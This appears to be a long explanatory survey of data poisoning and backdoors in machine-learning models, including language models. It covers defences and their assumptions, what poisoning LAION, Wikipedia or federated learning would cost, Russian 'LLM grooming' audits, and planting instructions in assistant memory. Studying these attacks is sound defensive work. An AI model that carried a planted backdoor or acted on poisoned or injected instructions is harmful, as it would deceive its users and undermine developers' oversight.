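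Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to recover backdoor triggers defined by meaning, such as the year being 2028. They assumed the auditor already knows what the backdoor makes the model do. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

A developer can also monitor a model in use without knowing the trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis* cites experiments in which simple classifiers used a model's internal activations to predict whether it was about to misbehave. Given one triggered and one ordinary input, the classifiers ranked the triggered one as more suspicious over 99% of the time. The researchers had planted these backdoors themselves, and the classifiers might do worse on backdoors that an attacker designed to evade them.

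### Telling a trigger from a natural feature

In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue that no defence can recognise backdoors in general, because a trigger predicts a label in the same way as the natural features a classifier learns to use.

In one experiment, researchers pasted hats onto some of the cats in ImageNet and left the labels unchanged. The trained network then tended to classify other things as cats if they wore a hat. If the cats had really worn hats when they were photographed, the dataset could have been the same, and so could the network trained on it. A detector that sees only the data must give the same answer in both cases, so it either misses the attack or raises a false alarm. The adversaries of Gold and of Kearns and Li defeated learners in a similar way, by making two different target concepts produce the same data.

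Such triggers can also arise without an attacker. Adding a tennis ball to a picture of something else can make a network trained on ordinary ImageNet classify it as "tennis ball". Adding antlers to an image makes a network trained on CIFAR-10 more likely to classify it as a deer. Neural Cleanse might therefore find a suspiciously small trigger in a clean network. That result may be useful to a developer who wants to remove every easily exploited weakness, but it does not show that anyone poisoned the data.

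Khaddaj and colleagues support the argument with examples rather than a formal impossibility theorem. The argument doesn't rule out useful defences that add an assumption about the attack or the clean data. The table lists the assumptions behind the main defences.

| Defence | What the developer needs | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | The training data and a limit on the amount of poison | Poisoned examples have features unlike those of the rest of their class |
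| SAGE | The training data and a few verified examples | Undiscovered poison resembles the confirmed poison |
| EPIC | The training data and control of training | Harmful examples have isolated gradients |
| Voting | The training data and control of training | Useful features occur in more examples than the attacker can poison |
| Neural Cleanse | The model and some correctly labelled examples | The trigger is small and works on most inputs |
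| Bullwinkel's scanner | The model, including its internals | The model has memorised the poison and the trigger is a fixed string |
| Comparison of weights | The weights before and after fine-tuning, and clean models | Clean fine-tuning does not change the weights in the same way |

An attacker who knows which defence a developer uses can try to break the assumption behind it. Khaddaj and colleagues looked for an assumption that would be hard to break, and proposed that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data. They measure a feature's strength by how much adding one training example with that feature changes the model's output on other examples that have it. They argue that if a natural feature were stronger than the trigger, the attacker could have used that feature instead.

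To estimate these effects, they trained 100,000 small networks, each on a random half of CIFAR-10. They then searched for groups of examples that strongly reinforced one another, and removed the 10% of training examples that appeared most often in these groups. Across eight attacks, undefended networks classified between 11% and 76% of triggered images correctly. After removal and retraining, the networks classified between 83% and 85% correctly, and accuracy on ordinary images fell by 1.6 to 3.3 points. In the same tests, spectral signatures repaired some networks almost completely, but in two attacks that mislabelled 5% of the data, accuracy on triggered images stayed below 14%.

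The assumption failed in one of the eight attacks, which used so much poison that the network learned the backdoor fully from half of it. Further poisoned examples made no difference, so by this measure the trigger had almost no strength. It became the strongest feature again only when Khaddaj and colleagues trained on smaller samples, 30% of the data. They also knew the data contained a backdoor. On a clean dataset, the same procedure would discard the examples that support some strong natural feature.

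An attacker who controls the training process, or at least the random numbers it uses, can defeat even an inspection of the finished model. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) shows that such an attacker can make a backdoored model look exactly like a clean one to anybody without a secret key. Somebody who only supplies data does not have this control.

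## What real attackers can know and do

Most poisoning experiments begin with the poison already in the training set. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) pointed out that researchers had assumed this access in hundreds of papers without asking how an attacker would get it. An attacker also needs enough poison, and some attacks require knowing the training method, knowing the input to be misclassified, or controlling the labels. The poison must then survive whatever the developer does to the data and the model.

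### Access to the training data

Some image datasets are too large or too legally risky to distribute as files, so their maintainers instead publish a list of web addresses with a caption or label for each image. Each user then downloads the images from those addresses. Anyone who gains control of an address after the maintainers compiled the list can decide what later users receive from it.

Carlini and colleagues calculated that an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two sets of captioned images, for $60. That is about 41,000 of the 408 million images listed in LAION-400M, or 75,000 of the 747 million in COYO-700M. An attack can succeed with far fewer. When the researchers replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025%, in their own copy of LAION-400M, the model trained on it gave a chosen image the attacker's label 60% of the time.

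Carlini and colleagues also studied Wikipedia, whose periodic copies go into the training data of many language models. Editors usually revert vandalism quickly, but a copy made before they do preserves it. The researchers estimated that an attacker could get malicious edits to 6.5% of English articles into a copy if nothing else prevented it. They made no edits themselves, and expected bans and limits on editing to keep a real attacker well below that figure.

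After a warning from Carlini and colleagues, the maintainers of six datasets began publishing a cryptographic hash for each image, a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes at all. The most popular download program gained an option to check these hashes. Three datasets released after the warning still had none, perhaps because checking hashes can mean discarding many images. Of the 3.3 million images in a dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original files. A developer who kept only the matching images would discard most of those still online, even though many had probably just changed size or format.

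Many developers don't train on web-scale data. *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023) reports a survey of 271 practitioners, 71.6% of whom said outsiders had no access to their training data. Almost half of that group used no public data, but 10% took more than three-quarters of their data from public sources, which an outsider might have altered before they collected it. Of all participants, 48.1% fine-tuned models someone else had trained, so poison in the original model could carry over to theirs even if their own data were clean.

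### How much poison an attacker can afford

The same study compared its survey with 16 poisoning papers, 13 of which altered 10–30% of the training data. Ten percent of LAION-400M would be 41 million images, a thousand times as many as the $60 would have bought. Cinà and colleagues remark that an attack's success is hardly surprising when the attacker controls a large part of the training set. *Mithridates* (2023) adds that moderation on public platforms makes it expensive to obtain a large share of the data, and that developers can limit how much they take from any one source.

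The argument over budgets has been sharpest in federated learning, where many users' devices train a shared model. Each device trains on its own data and sends only a parameter update to a central server, which combines the updates. Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues objected in *Back to the Drawing Board* (2021) that studies of availability attacks in this setting assumed the attacker controlled 20–50% of the participants. Google's Gboard keyboard has about a billion installations, so an attacker would need 250 million phones to control 25% of them.

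They consider 0.1% of devices a practical maximum for an attacker who only tampers with the data on devices, and 0.01% for one who breaks into devices and alters the updates directly. They estimate that a cheap phone costs about $25, so 0.01% of a billion devices would cost $2.5 million and 25% would cost more than $6 billion. The attacker would also need skilled engineers to keep up with changes to the app, and a team with that much access to people's phones could make money more easily by stealing from bank accounts.

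The table shows how far these smaller attacks lowered accuracy when the server simply averaged all the updates.

| Data | No attack | Poisoned data on 0.1% of devices | Altered updates from 0.01% of devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten characters (FEMNIST) | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Shopping records (Purchase) | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

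Shejwalkar and colleagues call this "highly robust", which is too strong for the results in the last column, because elsewhere they describe a fall from 85% to between 78% and 82% as significant for a commercial service. Their claim is better supported for servers with a simple defence, such as a cap on the size of each update, where accuracy fell by less than one point in most settings even with 1% of devices compromised.

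*MPAF* (Cao and Gong, 2022) replied that an attacker doesn't need real phones, because simulating devices on a computer is cheap. When 10% of the participants were fake, accuracy on the shopping records fell by 32%, even though the server discarded extreme values and knew how many fakes there were. Shejwalkar and colleagues had excluded this case, arguing that a service that admits millions of fake accounts should fix its identity checks before using federated learning. *XFED* (2026) agrees that such checks may limit fake devices, but argues that malware on real devices is a realistic way to control a significant proportion of participants. *BadSampler* (2024) accepts the ranges that Shejwalkar and colleagues proposed and designs an attack to work within them.

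Much of this disagreement is about how well a service can verify its users, and it concerns only availability attacks, not backdoors. Backdoors may need as few as 250 documents, so criticism of inflated budgets applies mainly to claims that an outsider could make a large model worse in general.

### Knowledge of the training method

An outsider usually knows little about the model in training. In the survey of practitioners, the most common arrangement (32.8%) let outsiders submit inputs and see the model's outputs but gave them no access to its parameters or training data. Another 25.1% gave outsiders no access at all. In federated learning, users query a different model from the one in training, so even unlimited queries would not reveal the next version.

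This matters most for attacks that compute their poison against a particular network. Schwarzschild and colleagues observed that reported success often depended on specific, sometimes unrealistic choices of architecture and training method. Gradient matching, for example, usually failed on a Google service whose methods the researchers didn't know.

An attacker who only repeats an association between a trigger and a response needs much less information. The face-recognition attack with glasses and the backdoors planted with 250 documents both worked without any calculation on the victim's model. Attackers can also make a good guess at the victim's model when many developers start from the same public one.

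### Knowledge of the input and control of labels

Cinà and colleagues object that some attacks implicitly require exact knowledge of the test input. An attacker could plausibly have this knowledge if they will supply the input themselves, such as a malware file or a loan application. It is less plausible for a photograph that someone else will take, because the angle and light can change the result. Researchers still often assume this knowledge in laboratory work. For example, each targeted attack that Han and colleagues used to test SAGE in 2026 aimed at one fixed image.

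A backdoor attacker has to get the trigger into the model's input but doesn't need to know the rest of it. Only 4.7% of the practitioners surveyed gave outsiders access to both the training data and the model's inputs. That figure doesn't count data altered at a public source before the developer collected it. Public chatbots are more exposed, since outsiders write the prompts and much of the training text.

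Control of labels matters less than it might seem. Carlini and colleagues simulated an attacker who could not change any captions. They looked for captions that already fitted the attacker's purpose and replaced only the images. In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token of a text, so anyone who writes a web page supplies both the input and the "label".

Changing data that a developer has already collected is much harder. *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2022) calls such attacks less realistic than adding new examples, because they assume that the attacker has broken into the developer's database. The relabelling and replacement attacks of learning theory need this kind of access unless the attacker can alter the data before the developer collects it.

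### Getting through the filters

In DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), researchers at the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, checked whether known propaganda had reached a real model. They first searched for it in Common Crawl, a public archive that adds about 2 billion items a month and supplies training text for many language models. They then gave the opening sentence of an article to Llama 3.1 405B Base, a Meta model without chat training, to see whether it would produce the rest.

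Common Crawl archived an article by the Russian state outlet RT about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine at least 17 times in 2023, and Llama reproduced it almost word for word. The archive also held nearly 10,000 pages from a site belonging to Doppelgänger, another Russian operation, but attempts to make Llama reproduce any of them failed. Many pages from Glassbridge, a network of Chinese public-relations firms, were archived without their text because Common Crawl's software could not read them. Some press releases that Glassbridge sites had carried did reach the model.

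An attacker therefore can't count on a page reaching the model just because it is in a public archive. Meta removes duplicates, filters the text and scores its quality before training. The test is an imperfect measure of what gets through, because a model can learn from an article without being able to recite it. A chatbot that can recite an article also would not necessarily present its claims as true. Post-training may also weaken or remove what the model has learned.

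### Worst-case and likely attackers

Few real attackers meet all these conditions, but theorists have a good reason to assume one who does. Let $T_{\text{weak}}$ be the altered training sets that a weaker attacker can produce and $T_{\text{strong}}$ the larger collection available to a stronger one. If J measures how well the trained model M serves the attacker, then

$$\max_{\tilde D\in T_{\text{weak}}} J\big(M(\tilde D)\big)\;\le\;\max_{\tilde D\in T_{\text{strong}}} J\big(M(\tilde D)\big).$$

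A defence that keeps the damage from a stronger attacker below some limit also keeps the damage from a weaker one below it. If the weaker attacker knows too little to find its best attack, the damage will be smaller still. The proof therefore doesn't depend on predicting who will attack or what they will know.

The same reasoning doesn't work for attacks. An all-knowing attacker's success rate says little about how often a real one will succeed, which depends on three probabilities:

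$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{attempt})\times P(\text{conditions hold}\mid\text{attempt})\times P(\text{success}\mid\text{conditions hold}).$$

Laboratory experiments usually measure only how often an attack succeeds when its stated conditions are met. If an attack succeeds 90% of the time under those conditions, but only one attempt in 100 meets them and the rest fail, then 0.9% of attempts succeed.

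Defending against an unlikely attacker can do more harm than a likely attacker would. Shejwalkar and colleagues compared several defences on CIFAR-10 data spread over 1,000 devices. Accuracy was 86.6% with plain averaging and 46.9% with Krum, a method with theoretical guarantees that uses only the update closest to its neighbours. A service that adopted Krum would lose about 40 points of accuracy to protect itself from an attack on its data that, at practical budgets, lowered accuracy by 1.5 points. Capping the size of updates didn't lower accuracy.

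Cao and Gong nevertheless defend worst-case analysis. A server that picks devices at random will rarely pick a compromised one near the end of training, but if it does, the bad update can do substantial damage, with too little training left for honest updates to correct it. They argue that a system with this weakness isn't secure, however small the probability. Their argument is most persuasive for systems where a single failure would be very harmful, or that attract so many attackers that even rare failures will eventually occur.

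### The Pravda network

The best-known suspected attempt to poison language models involves the Pravda network, about 150 websites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin accounts. According to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*, the sites published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024. The Decoder reports that one site had fewer than 1,000 visitors a day, which suggests people are not the main audience.

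The American Sunlight Project, which studies disinformation, called this "LLM grooming" in early 2025. Its researchers' article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, refers only to a "potential intent" to influence chatbots. There is more direct evidence of intent for a different Russian operation. Lautman's *Russia Is Trying to Groom AI Into Repeating Its Lies* relays a Bloomberg report on leaked plans for reference websites built specifically to end up in AI datasets. The plans don't show that the operation succeeded, and *LLMs grooming or data voids?* points out that Russian campaigns often exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets.

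Four audits have measured how often chatbots repeat such claims. In March 2025 the company NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories from the Pravda network. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* tested four chatbots a month later. In 2026 the British think tank Demos used claims from a different Russian outlet that is under EU sanctions; InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026) describes the study. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) looked at topics with little or no mainstream coverage.

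| Audit | Chatbots or models | Questions about | Answers that repeated or supported the claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | 10 | False stories from the Pravda network | 33% |
| *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, April 2025 | 4 | Pravda claims, some widely debunked and some obscure | 5% |
| Demos, July 2026 | 5 | Claims from another Russian outlet | About 17% |
| GDI, October 2026 | 2 | Contested claims on topics with little coverage | 70% and 71% |

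These figures don't show a trend, because the audits used different questions and counted different things. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* criticises NewsGuard for not publishing its full list of questions and for mixing answers that repeated a claim with answers that flagged it as disinformation. In its own test, 34 of 416 answers referred to Pravda sites, and only four of those used the sites to support a false claim. The 34 answers came from narrow questions about details that mainstream media had not covered. The study concludes that "data voids", subjects on which reliable information is scarce, are the likelier cause, and that there is little evidence of grooming.

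The two explanations are compatible. The study argues that successful grooming would affect answers to all kinds of questions, but a flood of propaganda should work best where little honest text competes with it. GDI warns that adversaries can create such gaps as well as exploit them. Still, the pattern suggests that people who ask ordinary questions seldom see this material. Volný's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI* reports that the German Pravda site had published over 800,000 articles in three years, but chatbots named the network as a source in only two of 30 queries by the broadcaster NDR.

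Even if only a small share of chatbot answers contain propaganda, the total can be large. The American Sunlight Project's *How many LLM users are exposed to Russian propaganda?* estimates that chatbots in the European Union give at least 500,000 Russian-influenced answers about Ukraine every month. The estimate is rough because it uses Ukraine's popularity in Google searches to infer how often people ask chatbots about the country.

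None of these audits shows that anyone has poisoned a model's training data. A chatbot that links to a Pravda article has probably found it through a web search. Public accounts often confuse search results with training data. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) refers to training data in its title, but NewsGuard, which it quotes, spoke of "retrieved data". The Alliance for Securing Democracy says that Pravda's content enters the training data of major chatbots, but the NewsGuard tests it cites covered only the chatbots' answers.

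DFRLab looked at training data and found that Common Crawl held 37 articles from the English Pravda site in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later. But Llama's knowledge cutoff was December 2023, before the Pravda network published most of its material, so the researchers could not test whether a model had learned from it.

They still predict that this material will "almost certainly skew" future models. That is plausible for obscure subjects, but on widely covered subjects, 40,000 pages would be mixed with far more honest text, since even one monthly crawl has about 50,000 times as many items. DFRLab also cites the 250-document experiment, which did not test this kind of influence.

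A developer can stop a chatbot from retrieving Pravda pages by blocking the sites, but a model that has already learned from the pages needs further training or retraining from scratch on cleaner data.

### Confirmed cases

As of October 2026, nobody has publicly confirmed a case of poisoned training data causing harm through a deployed frontier model. Carlini and colleagues looked for signs of a real attack in two image datasets and found none. The one site that fitted the pattern belonged to someone who had bought the address to show advertisements. Nightshade and Poison Fountain are open attempts to poison models, but nobody has publicly confirmed that either has damaged a deployed frontier model.

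This is only weak evidence that no attack has happened. A good backdoor stays hidden until somebody uses it, and outsiders can rarely inspect a frontier model's training data.

Attackers may also prefer methods that work faster than poisoning training data. ITPro's *The hidden cost of data poisoning in machine learning* reports that Microsoft found 50 attempts by 31 companies, within 60 days, to make AI assistants recommend their brands by planting instructions in the assistants' memory. Microsoft called this "AI recommendation poisoning", but it alters a system already in use, so a company can check the result immediately. If the company poisoned training data instead, it might wait months for a new model and never learn whether its pages got through the filters.

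### What official guidance asks of developers

The 2025 NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues, which is voluntary, describes defences against poisoning at several stages, including cleaning the training data, using training methods that are less sensitive to poison, and inspecting the finished model for backdoors. It also warns that existing defences have limits.

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and its partners issued more practical advice on data security in the same year. As ExecutiveGov summarises it, organisations should verify where data come from when they collect them and check the data's quality. Hashes help with part of this, but they show only that a file hasn't changed since its hash was recorded, so a page that was malicious from the start will pass.

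Article 15 of the EU's AI Act covers only high-risk systems, such as those that decide who gets a job or a loan. Their providers must build in measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and respond to attacks on the training data or on pretrained components. Including pretrained components matters because many developers fine-tune someone else's model. The article sets no amount of poisoned data that a system must withstand, so developers still have to choose a threat model themselves.
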